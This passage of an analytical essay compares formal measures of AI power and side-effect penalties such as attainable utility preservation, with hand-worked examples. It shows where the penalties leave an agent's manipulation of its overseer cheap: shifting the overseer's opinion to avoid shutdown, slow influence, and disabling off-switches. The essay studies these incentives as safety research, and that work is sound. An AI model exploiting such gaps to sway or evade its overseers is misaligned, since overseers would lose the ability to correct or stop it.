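I think Oberman is right on both points, so I would use the measures for different questions. Empowerment is better for testing whether an agent's choices make any difference, while POWER and attainable utility are better for measuring how much that difference is worth to an agent with given goals.

### Where a second agent enters each formula

POWER and attainable utility represent the person only through the transition probabilities, as does any MDP that treats the other party as part of the environment. These probabilities determine which visit distributions are in F(s) and what each action is worth for a given goal. The goal distribution covers the agent's possible goals and stays the same when the person's goals change.

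Even so, Turner wants his penalty to account for how humans and other agents respond to the AI system's actions.

Empowerment represents the person through the probability of each sensor reading given each action. If the sensor also reads something about the person, they are part of what the agent might control, so an effect on them can raise the score even if they do nothing in response.

Shah and colleagues, unusually, model the other agents explicitly. They measure how strongly each agent's actions affect its own later state and the later states of the others. An agent's effect on itself is the signal in its empowerment, and other agents' effects on it are noise that obscures the signal. When agent 1 affects agent 2, the effect counts directly only as noise in agent 2's score, and agent 1 gets no direct credit for it. In simulations of two mechanically linked agents that each maximise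 their own empowerment, one comes to dominate if they differ in strength, and they cooperate if they are about equally strong. One agent can therefore come to dominate another without ever being rewarded for power over it. Shah and colleagues say that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but they leave this for future work.

Oberman's model also includes the person explicitly. It records what they would do without advice and how much of their behaviour now follows advice. The system's messages can change how much they follow advice, but their wants stay fixed. Oberman expects a long relationship with an adviser to change people's wants as well, but he leaves that out of the model.

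## Why a change in another agent's goals does not count in itself

The formulas for POWER and attainable utility contain no term for what the person wants, and the formula for empowerment contains one only if the agent's sensor reads those wants. Changing the wants can still change the scores indirectly, because people who want different things act differently, and their actions affect what the agent can reach.

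### The argument in steps

For POWER, the argument goes as follows.

1. An agent's POWER depends only on the futures it can reach and on a fixed goal distribution.
2. Every goal in the distribution is outcome-only.
3. An outcome-only goal gives two futures the same value if they contain the same outcomes, with the same probabilities and at the same times, whatever the person wants in each.
4. So a change in what the person wants can change POWER only by changing the chances of outcomes that the agent can arrange.

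The first step restates the definition that Turner and colleagues give. The second is an assumption about how the modeller sets things up, and the third follows from it by a line of algebra. Write each state as a pair (x, d), where x is the outcome and d records what the person wants. A future f makes f(x, d) discounted visits to each pair. An outcome-only goal assigns the pair a reward r(x), which is the same for every d. The value of the future is then

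Σ f(x, d) · r(x) = Σ r(x) · [ Σ f(x, d) ]

The sum on the left runs over all pairs. On the right, the outer sum runs over outcomes and the sum in brackets runs over everything the person might want. The sum in brackets is the total number of visits to outcome x, so the person's wants no longer appear. The best value for each goal, and therefore the average of the best values, depends only on these totals.

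The same reasoning applies to attainable utility, which uses a single goal instead of an average over goals. Empowerment is defined without goals, so for it we assume instead that the agent's sensor reads only outcomes. If each action gives each outcome the same probability in two situations, the agent has the same number of bits of empowerment in both.

A change in someone's wants may alter what the agent can reach without changing its power score, which the words "only by" in the conclusion allow. This happens with the converted person, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a reason to accept it. If a measure of power is to help predict the behaviour of agents whose goals nobody knows, it should not depend on which particular outcomes they can bring about, so relabelling the outcomes should not change an agent's power. The agent can reach only Y with the independent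 person and only X with the converted person. Swapping the two labels turns one situation into the other, so on this principle the agent has equal power in both.

### The running example solved

The figures below come from applying the published definitions to the running example by hand, and none of the works cited contains them.

As before, POWER is 1/2 with an independent or converted person and 2/3 with an obedient one.

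Before the agent acts, the person is still independent, and the agent has one chance to convert them permanently. The person will choose X if converted and Y if left alone, so the agent can reach both outcomes and its POWER is 2/3. POWER falls to 1/2 whether the agent converts the person, which leaves only X, or lets the chance pass, which leaves only Y.

| Situation | Outcomes the agent can reach | POWER | Empowerment |
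|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person, no way to convert them | Y | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Independent person, agent can still convert them | X or Y | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Converted person | X | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Obedient person | X or Y | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Spectator, outcome fixed at X | X | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Spectator, agent chooses the outcome | X or Y | 2/3 | 1 bit |

The two spectator rows hold whether or not the agent can change the spectator's attitude, and both before and after it does. If the agent gets a spectator who hated the outcome to approve of it, the agent's score stays the same.

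Suppose an attempt at conversion succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the person choosing Y. The attempt raises the agent's expected reward by q times the amount by which its reward for X exceeds its reward for Y, so it is worth making only if the agent prefers X. Averaged over all goals, the option adds q/6, so POWER is 1/2 + q/6 before the attempt and 1/2 afterwards, whether or not the attempt worked. If q is 1/2, POWER before the attempt is 7/12 and empowerment is 0.32 bits. The scores are the same for a person who grants half of all requests for X, because the agent can arrange the same chances of X in both cases.

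Any irreversible choice lowers POWER in the same way, so the fall from 2/3 to 1/2 is not a penalty for converting people. A traveller with a ticket valid on either of two trains has more options before boarding than after. The fall also does not mean that the agent is worse off. The agents that choose to convert the person are those that prefer X, and their reward for X is the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3, so they get the full value of having had the choice. The score is 1/2 only because POWER averages over all the goals again after the conversion, as if the agent might now prefer Y.

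### Fanatics and yes-men

The converted person is a fanatic, and the obedient person is a yes-man. An agent with enough skill at propaganda, or with the right drugs, might be able to make either. Suppose it faces an independent person and can leave them alone, make them a fanatic for X or make them a yes-man. Turner and colleagues count one action as more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. Making a yes-man leads to a POWER of 2/3, while the other two actions lead to a POWER of 1/2. Making a yes-man is therefore more power-seeking than leaving the person alone, but making a fanatic is not.

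Option-based measures average over the preferences an agent might have, so a yes-man, who is useful under all of them, adds more to the agent's measured power than a fanatic for X, who is useful only if the agent prefers X.

This is also a problem for one natural test of manipulation. A designer could give an AI system a series of different goals and check whether the people around it end up wanting different things each time. The test would detect a system that makes fanatics, since they would share whatever goal the system had been given. It could miss a system that makes yes-men, because yes-men are useful for any goal, so the system could make people want the same thing each time.

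Empowerment ranks the two in the same order, and a result about *plasticity* helps explain why. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the extent to which what it observes can influence it. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In the running example, the person is the only part of the agent's environment that can respond to anything, so the agent's empowerment measures how far the person still responds to it. A yes-man, who responds to every request, gives 1 bit, while a fanatic who has stopped listening gives 0 bits, however much the agent had to change the person to make them a fanatic.

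This ranking makes some sense, since an agent that changes its plans can redirect a yes-man but not a fanatic. But fanatics have an advantage that neither score reflects. Suppose that with probability p somebody switches the agent off before it can make its request, and that the yes-man chooses Y if nobody asks for anything. The agent can then get X with probability at most 1 − p. Its POWER with the yes-man is 1/2 + (1 − p)/6, which is higher than the fanatic's 1/2 unless the agent is certain to be switched off. Yet an agent that wants X does better with the fanatic, who delivers X every time. Founders of religions and political movements want followers who will carry on without them, but an average over all possible goals does not count having such followers as an advantage.

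Turner opens his dissertation with a scenario in which this kind of influence matters. Thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and resources, much as Facebook does now, and humanity loses control of the future without any single system taking over. He calls the details implausible and offers the scenario only as an illustration. Still, each system might score low on an option-based measure, because it may be able to bring about only a small range of outcomes.

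### Concentrating the goal distribution

One reply is that the even-handed average is at fault, and that if the agent wants X, the modeller can give more weight to goals that favour X. Suppose all the weight is split between two all-or-nothing goals. The first has weight w and gives reward 1 for X and 0 for Y, and the second has weight 1 − w and gives 0 for X and 1 for Y.

| The person | POWER | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 |
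|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − w | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Converted | w | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Obedient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, agent can still convert them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Converting the independent person changes the score by 2w − 1 (first two rows). At w = 0.5 the change is zero. At w = 1 the conversion raises the score from 0 to 1, and using up the option to convert does not lower it. The definition allows w = 1, and Turner and colleagues extend their results to distributions that contain only one goal.

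But at w = 1 the score is the best chance of X that the agent can get, which is its attainable utility for X, and no longer measures a range of anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* acknowledges that "power" has a similar everyday sense, the ability to bring about what you desire. It also discusses an objection by the philosopher Gallow, who points out that if power means the ability to pursue your own ends effectively, then power is useful by definition.

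A measure tied to the agent's own goal is also odd because the agent can raise its score just by changing that goal. An agent that wants X and faces the independent person scores 0. If it starts wanting Y instead, it gets a perfect score of 1, though nothing else in the world has changed.

Concentrating the weight does not make the score sensitive to the person's goals either. The agent scores 1 whether it converts the person, locks them out of Y, or finds that they wanted X all along. The modeller has removed the penalty on conversion, but conversion still counts only because it leads to the outcome.

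Turner and colleagues also compare two situations without settling on one set of weights. They take a goal distribution, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each situation. Here, for every version that puts weight w on X, another puts weight w on Y. If one ranks the converted person above the independent person, the other does the reverse, so the count is a tie whatever weights the modeller starts with.

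The assumption that goals concern only outcomes is easier to give up. Turner and colleagues assign rewards to whole states. If a state includes a variable for what the spectator wants, some goals can depend on that variable, and a change in the spectator's desires can then raise the score.

### When the other party is a player

In a model with several players, each of them has goals of their own. Stavrianos extends POWER to such models using Bayesian games, in which every player first learns their own *type* and then all of them act at once. A type here can stand for a goal. A strategy gives the player's action, or a probability for each action, for every type they might have. In symbols, player i's POWER is

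POWERᵢ(σ) = average over i's goals of [ max over aᵢ of i's expected reward, given aᵢ and σ₋ᵢ ]

where aᵢ is the player's own action and σ₋ᵢ lists everyone else's strategies, which stay fixed. In a comment on the post, Turner recalls that he first considered assuming that all the others would do their worst against whatever goal the player had. He decided that this "wasn't quite right", because the relevant situation is what the others are actually going to do.

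(A note that Turner later added to Stavrianos's post calls it a misconception to treat the rewards used in training as specifying a system's goals. POWER needs reward functions only as a way of writing down how good each outcome would be for a possible agent, so the warning leaves the argument alone.)

The person's goals now appear in the model, but they affect the agent's score only through the person's actions. The one real difference from an MDP is that the person may behave differently depending on what the agent wants, because the two players' goals can be correlated in a Bayesian game. In an MDP, the person behaves the same way for every agent goal included in the average.

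Suppose that the person alone decides between X and Y and that the agent can do nothing at all. If the person shares the agent's rewards, they choose whichever outcome the agent likes better, and its POWER is 2/3. If their rewards are the exact opposite, they choose the outcome it likes less, and its POWER is 1/3, the mean of the smaller of two draws. Turning an enemy into an ally therefore doubles the agent's POWER, although it controls nothing in either case. (The enemy is not the contrarian, who reacts to requests and is therefore as useful as a yes-man.)

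The first step of the argument needs rewording for this version of POWER. The score depends on which outcomes the agent can get *for each goal it might have*. An ally improves these outcomes without giving the agent any control, but only if the ally acts.

Stavrianos's main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. The players' POWER adds up to at least that number, and equals it exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is already responding as well as possible to the others. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. The first wins 1 and the second loses 1 if the coins match, and the reverse happens if they don't. If both plan to show heads, the first player can get 1 by sticking to the plan and the second can get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both toss their coins,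 neither can expect better than 0, so their POWER adds up to 0. A player's mistakes give the others more power, so total POWER falls as everyone plays better.

The theorem takes everyone's goals as given. Suppose that the first player persuades the second to enjoy matching. The rewards no longer have a constant sum. Both players can show heads and get 1 each, so their POWER adds up to 2 even though nobody is making a mistake. Each player's POWER has risen from 0 to 1 compared with the game in which both tossed their coins, so the scores don't show who persuaded whom.

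A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, defines a quantity that does respond directly to changes in goals:

α = max over a of Σ uᵢ(a) − Σ max over a of uᵢ(a)

where a is a combination of everyone's actions and uᵢ(a) is player i's reward for it. The first term is the best total that the players could get together. The second is the total they would get if each could have their favourite result at the same time. α is −2 for matching pennies and rises to 0 once both players enjoy matching. But α describes the whole game. It would rise just as much if the second player had persuaded the first to enjoy mismatches, so it measures agreement and not anyone's influence. The post leaves open how α relates to the scarcity of POWER.

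*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post whose author describes its results as unreviewed, comes closer to giving credit for a conversion. It measures an event's impact by how much the event shifts the expected value of one numerical outcome, beyond what the event's causes had already revealed. In one example, a referee tosses a coin, every player shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. The measure assigns all the impact to the coin and none to the shouting.

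In the running example, this picks out the agent's part in a conversion. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to convert the person, and count X as 1 and Y as 0. Once the coin lands, the expected outcome moves from 1/2 to either 1 or 0. The person's own choice then has no impact, because whether they were converted has already settled what they will choose. However, an agent that was certain to convert the person would also have no impact, since its action would not change the expected outcome. The spectator's change of heart counts only if the modeller picks the spectator's approval as the numerical outcome.

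### The ability to convert

A defender of option-based measures can reply that power is an ability, as Morriss argued, and that the scores in the running example are therefore correct. The agent's POWER is 2/3 while it can convert the person and 1/2 once it has used up that ability. This reply is a good answer to the complaint about the penalty. It also fits a case in which the agent can switch the person's goal back and forth without limit until the person chooses. The agent's POWER then stays at 2/3, as with a yes-man, even though the person sincerely wants X at some moments and Y at others.

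The reply works less well if the agent has another way to get what it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Given these dispositions, each friend can get any pizza on the menu and so has absolute power over the order. Now suppose one of them also learns how to make the others crave anchovies. This is a real ability, since using it would lead the others to order anchovies on their own. But the friend's POWER doesn't rise, because every pizza was already within reach and the score was already at its maximum.

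The spectator is a harder case for the defender. An agent that can make the spectator approve of anything has that ability whether or not it uses it, yet its score is the same as if it lacked the ability. A defender could say that this isn't power in the relevant sense, since nothing changes except in the spectator's head. That is consistent, but it relies on a view about which changes matter, not on the difference between having an ability and using it.

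For empowerment, the defence also depends on which version of the measure the modeller uses. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how the definition has changed. In the original version, the agent fixes a sequence of actions in advance. A later version by Capdepuy lets the agent react to what it observes, and replaces the original quantity with *directed information*, which sums the information that the actions so far provide about each new observation, given the earlier observations. In Abel and colleagues' generalisation, the modeller specifies which stretch of actions and which stretch of observations to include. The agent in the running example has 1 bit of empowerment if those actions include the conversion, and none if they start after it.

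The ability to react matters for persuasion because persuaders watch their audience. Suppose the person is in one of two equally likely moods, and the agent learns which one only after it has started. In one mood the person does what the agent asks, and in the other they do the opposite. An agent that has to fix its request in advance can't change the chances of X and Y, so it has 0 bits. If it can see the mood first, it knows what to ask for and has 1 bit. POWER allows policies that respond to the current state, so it gives 2/3 if the state includes the mood.

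Option-based measures therefore do register influence over other people's goals whenever it gives the agent a wider choice of outcomes, and the Bayesian-game version of POWER also registers an ally who acts on shared goals. However, if all the goals are outcome-only and their weights are fixed, the agent gets the same score in any two situations that offer it the same chances of outcomes for each of its possible goals, regardless of what the other person wants in each or who made them want it. The same holds for empowerment if the sensor reads only outcomes and each action leads to the same outcome probabilities in both situations.

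## Why side-effect penalties leave manipulation of an overseer cheap

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what an agent could attain. Turner designed it to let the agent do its job without disturbing everything else. But if changing someone's mind leaves attainable utility the same, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid doing so. This matters most when that person is an overseer, who checks the agent's work and can stop it.

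### How the penalties work

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will make mistakes when they specify rewards. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and try again, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, although nobody yet knows what that goal is. Turner and colleagues propose preserving its ability to pursue many other goals, on the theory that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint, for example, hinders every goal that involves a clean floor.

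AUP has four steps:

1. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random.
2. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after taking action a, and how well it could do after doing nothing (∅) for one step.
3. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the total for doing nothing.
4. It multiplies the result by a severity setting, λ, and subtracts it from its ordinary reward.

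In symbols, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q(s, a; Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ)| / Σ Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ)

The designer also has to decide what to compare an action with. If the comparison is with the starting state, the penalty would count changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it is with a world in which the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt would have a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot. AUP avoids both problems by comparing, at each step, acting with not acting.

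Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Its penalty is proportional to

Σ max(0, reach₀(g) − reach(g))

where the sum runs over all states g. Here reach(g) is close to 1 if the agent can get to g quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all, and reach₀(g) is what this number would have been if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues treat this as a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal per state and no charge for increases.

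These penalties apply to increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent expects somebody to switch it off unless it hides. Hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it.

Both penalties can register a conversion in the running example. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives reward 1 for X and another gives reward 1 for Y, and the agent has a single chance to influence the independent person. The charges, before scaling, are:

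| What the agent does | Attainable utility for X and Y afterwards | AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes them a fanatic for X | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes them a yes-man | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes a spectator's attitude | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Making a fanatic gains X and loses Y, and the two cancel out in POWER's average. AUP takes absolute differences before adding, so both count, and it penalizes making a fanatic more than making a yes-man. This is an advantage over POWER, but it depends on the person's choice between X and Y, and AUP still doesn't penalize changing the spectator's attitude.

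### Tests in toy worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or wait, for at most 20 steps. It usually earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and the experimenters deducted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect being tested. The agent did not observe this penalty.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
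|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces to and fro | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

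The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version that learned without a model failed the Correction test. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to pass the Options test. When Turner and colleagues removed AUP's design choices one at a time, the version that penalized only decreases failed Correction, as expected from their argument about shutdown.

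Two of these worlds contain a person. One person only walks back and forth, the other only waits for a pallet, and neither has an opinion of the agent. Nobody decides to use the off-switch either, because shutdown happens automatically unless the agent disables the switch within two steps.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score was the distance between the green cells at the end of the game and where they would have been without the agent. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network generated from 100,000 frames of random exploration. Turner and colleagues compared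 AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, given the same task but no penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Add grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells, new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, although they vary a lot between tasks. Most of the averages cover four sets of eight game worlds, with five training runs on each set, and the agents played in the worlds they had trained on. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not fully explain it.

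Their paper's opening list of harmful side effects includes "content recommenders which radicalize their users". But their method does not model any other agent, and SafeLife has no users to radicalise. They also warn that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in its auxiliary values. According to the 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, existing work had studied a single agent's effects on its environment, and side effects among several agents were an open question. None of these experiments contained a person with changeable beliefs, so they give direct evidence about effects on crates and cell patterns but not on overseers.

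### An overseer with an opinion

This example is constructed, and its figures are calculated by hand from the published formulas. An overseer is dissatisfied with an agent's work. The agent has one chance to change the overseer's opinion, and doing so would take no more time or resources than doing nothing. The model's states do not include the overseer's opinion, so no auxiliary goal depends on it.

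Suppose first that the overseer's opinion affects only a rating in a file, and that no auxiliary goal depends on the opinion or the rating. The agent can then achieve each auxiliary goal exactly as well after changing the opinion as after doing nothing, so every difference is zero and the penalty is zero for any λ. If the agent's main reward includes the rating, the agent can get a better rating without a penalty.

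Suppose that a dissatisfied overseer would switch the agent off with probability p, and that the agent can attain nothing once it is off. Let V be the total utility, over all auxiliary goals, that the agent can attain if it stays on. The expected total is (1 − p)V if the agent does nothing and V if it changes the overseer's opinion. The differences sum to pV, and dividing by the total for doing nothing gives a penalty of p/(1 − p), before multiplying by λ. This is roughly p when p is small. The SafeLife version of AUP leaves out the division, so its penalty is exactly proportional to p.

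At the gridworld setting of λ = 0.67, the penalty for changing the overseer's mind is about 0.007 if the chance of shutdown, p, is 1%, and 0.67 if p is 50%. If a good rating is worth 1 to the agent and nothing else is at stake, the agent gains by changing the overseer's mind whenever p is below about 0.6.

A comparison with other actions shows that the agent is not penalized for the change of mind itself. The table below gives each penalty as a share of what the agent could attain by doing nothing, and the relative reachability figures exclude the switched-off state itself.

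| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an opinion that affects only a rating | Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the opinion of an overseer who might stop it | Falls from p to 0 | p/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Corrects the fault that the overseer objected to | Falls from p to 0 | p/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Tells a satisfied overseer about a fault | Rises from 0 to p | p | p |

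An agent that fixes its mistake receives the same penalty as one that persuades the overseer not to mind it, if the repair has no other effect on the auxiliary goals. An agent that admits a fault is also penalized, because the admission puts its continued operation at risk. The penalty therefore depends on whether the agent will keep operating, regardless of what happens in the overseer's mind.

Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of AUP, has a similar example with an off-switch. The auxiliary goals are to be in each of three squares, and disabling the switch raises all three from 0 to 1 if a human was about to use it. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95 if the human is 95% likely to use it, but only 0.001 if the human is 0.1% likely to use it.

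### The case for the penalty

Defenders of AUP can point out that these penalties work as Turner intended. An agent that gains control by influencing people raises its attainable utilities, and AUP penalizes such increases. In the off-switch example, Turner divides the 0.95 by the impact of a reference action, 0.5, which gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. The agent can gain at most 1 from its own goal, so it lets the human switch it off. An agent that talked the human out of it would face the same penalty.

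AUP is also meant to prevent only large harms. Turner writes that, given a safe impact measure, even a very intelligent agent with bad goals would do small bad things instead of big ones. He conjectures that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power, so an agent that gains little power should do limited damage. On this view, AUP does not have to prevent an undeserved rating, even though such a rating is a harm.

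This reply fails because the overseer's rating also affects whether mistakes in the reward get fixed. *Conservative Agency* justifies AUP by the designers' ability to notice such mistakes and correct them. An overseer who no longer sees anything wrong will not ask for a correction, so the agent stays able to pursue the correct goal, but nobody gives it that goal. Even if the manipulation does little harm at first, it disables the process that was supposed to keep the harm from growing.

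Turner also proves that, under the 2018 version of AUP, which considers every computable goal that depends on what the agent does and observes, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other. If changing the overseer's opinion helps the agent get good ratings that it can observe, its ability to achieve some other goal must also change. But the theorem does not establish how much weight that goal has in the penalty, and practical versions use a short list of goals that may not include it. A designer could add a goal about ratings, but the penalty would then also apply to earning good ratings honestly.

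Turner's remaining argument, about approval, is that if people commit to switching off an agent that misbehaves, misbehaving changes the agent's chance of shutdown, and AUP penalizes that change. He expects such an agent to do small bad things only if it is practically sure that nobody will find out. The incentive to behave therefore depends on what the overseer believes. If a harmful action also keeps the overseer content, the chance of shutdown doesn't change and this part of the penalty disappears.

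Turner knows that an agent might lower its penalty by dampening people's reactions. He proposes a rule, *intent verification*, that allows an action only if it serves the agent's main goal better than doing nothing. This would rule out actions whose only use is to reduce the penalty. But if the main goal includes getting a good rating from the overseer, the rule allows the agent to change the overseer's opinion, because doing so serves that goal.

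### Slow influence

An agent might also change the overseer's mind gradually. Suppose the overseer decides only once, at the end, whether to switch the agent off, and each of many small steps makes shutdown slightly less likely. Turner observes that judging a plan in smaller pieces can never reduce the sum of the absolute differences. Without scaling, the total penalty for gradual influence is therefore at least as large as the penalty for sudden influence.

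The division in the 2019 formula weakens this protection. Each small step makes the agent more likely to survive, which raises the total for doing nothing and so lowers the penalty for the next step. If p is 0.5, the penalty for changing the overseer's mind at once is 1 before multiplying by λ, while the penalty for doing it in ten equal steps is about 0.72. If p is 0.95, the penalties are 19 and about 4.1.

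A more serious problem is that the attainable utility of doing nothing assumes the agent waits for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. If the agent could still influence the overseer tomorrow, doing so today adds almost nothing to what it can attain. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with an off-switch. If the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, disabling it now incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount of 0.996.

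The proposed remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction after the action, then compare what the agent can attain with what it could have attained by doing nothing. The planning agents in the gridworlds looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for a switch that worked within two. It may not be enough for an overseer who reviews the agent once a quarter. If the agent could still change the overseer's mind after the simulated wait, its attainable utilities are the same whether or not it has already begun to do so, and beginning incurs no penalty. Once the overseer's opinion has changed, doing nothing leaves it changed, so no penalty arises later either. The comparison has to run until the overseer's decision, which requires a model that can predict that far ahead.

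### Influence that gains no control

Lengthening the comparison does not help if the agent's prospects never depended on the overseer. An overseer who trusts the agent completely would not stop it in any case, so p is already 0, and the agent incurs no penalty for changing that person's wants or beliefs unless the change affects an auxiliary goal in some other way. The penalty is therefore weakest for the least wary overseers.

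The same applies to the recommender that radicalises its users. If radicalised users spend more time on the service and so give the recommender more influence over later outcomes, AUP charges for the extra influence. If they watch as much as before and only their politics has changed, it charges nothing. (Whether trained systems do shift their users' preferences is a separate, empirical question.)

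Turner considered measuring impact by what people can attain instead of what the agent can attain. He rejected this as complicated, and argued that using the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy gives better behaviour. The proxy may be reasonable in cases involving vases and factory floors, since a broken machine is of no use to anybody. It fails in the constructed example because the agent can still do everything it could do before, and only the overseer's judgement has changed.

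*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a different reason to avoid side effects: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Its method adds a reward for staying able to do possible future tasks. But an agent that has changed its overseer's opinion can still do later tasks just as well, even if the overseer now sets different ones. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both this method and AUP protect the agent's own options.

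### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work still compares an action with doing nothing but no longer takes the absolute value of the difference. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the negative changes, because its penalty is meant to discourage harm to the environment. This avoids penalizing an agent for creating new possibilities, but it also removes the penalty for talking an overseer out of a shutdown.

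*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP the fourth of five terms. From highest to lowest priority, the assistant should wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. The AUP term compares the expected values of the auxiliary goals under the assistant's beliefs before and after an action. These beliefs are about the physical state of the world, and the formula doesn't include the overseer's beliefs.

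The truthfulness term penalizes some of the manipulation that the impact penalty misses. An assistant that says anything false loses points even if the lie has no effect on what it can attain, and because truthfulness ranks above impact and task reward, it cannot make up the loss by doing its task better. But the term scores messages rather than the opinions they produce, so two true messages score the same even if only one of them changes the overseer's mind. Nayebi also proves that the assistant benefits people on balance if the overseer is "vigilant", meaning that the overseer always switches it off when the available information makes shutdown the better choice. An overseer whose judgement has shifted may not meet that condition.

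For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a "control meter" between 0 and 1, which measures how much control people have lost. Each action moves the meter by an amount the designer sets, plus noise, and the assistant must not raise it more than doing nothing would. This addresses slow influence more directly than AUP does, because small losses add up on the meter. Whether a change in the overseer's opinion counts depends on the number the designer gives the action that caused it.

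Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change what the penalty compares. They replace attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks, and add up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default:

Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the default. An overseer's objection now counts even if that overseer cannot stop the agent, so the agent can be penalized for trying to change an opinion when p is 0. But the formula takes the overseers' ways of scoring as given. If one of them came to rate a harmful action the same as the default, that overseer would add nothing to the penalty. Overman and Bayati also raise λ after each observed failure and lower it after safe actions. This would help in that case, as long as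 failures are detected without relying on that overseer's opinion.

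## Adding other agents' goals to the state

An obvious way to make option-based measures account for what other people want is to include their wants in the state. The modeller often has to do this anyway to keep the model Markov. If the agent can convert the person in the running example before that person chooses, the state has to include a desire variable or something that serves the same purpose, such as a record of what the agent did.

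The spectator's attitude is different because nothing else in the model depends on it. The model is still a valid MDP without it, so the modeller can choose whether to include it.

Adding the variable doesn't change POWER by itself. The result also depends on whether the agent's possible goals may take the variable into account.

### Two kinds of goal

If all the goals are outcome-only, the original result returns, however much detail the desire variable contains.

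Turner and colleagues do not restrict goals in this way, so once a state includes a desire, a goal can reward X differently depending on whether a spectator approves of it. Their theorems about power-seeking then cover these combined states too. Such goals are fairly common among people. Some tyrants want to be loved as well as obeyed, and most parents would like their adult children to want to visit as well as to visit.

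With independent uniform draws, every combination of outcome and desire gets its own random reward, so two desires differ as much in reward as X and Y do. The figures for the running example in this section are again calculated by hand. The person wants either X or Y, the spectator either approves or disapproves, and the empowerment sensor reads both the outcome and the desire.

| Situation | Final states within reach | POWER, outcome-only goals | POWER, desire-dependent goals | Empowerment |
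|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted person | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Independent person, agent can still convert them | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Obedient person | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Spectator, agent can change only the attitude | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Spectator, agent controls outcome and attitude | 4 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2 bits |

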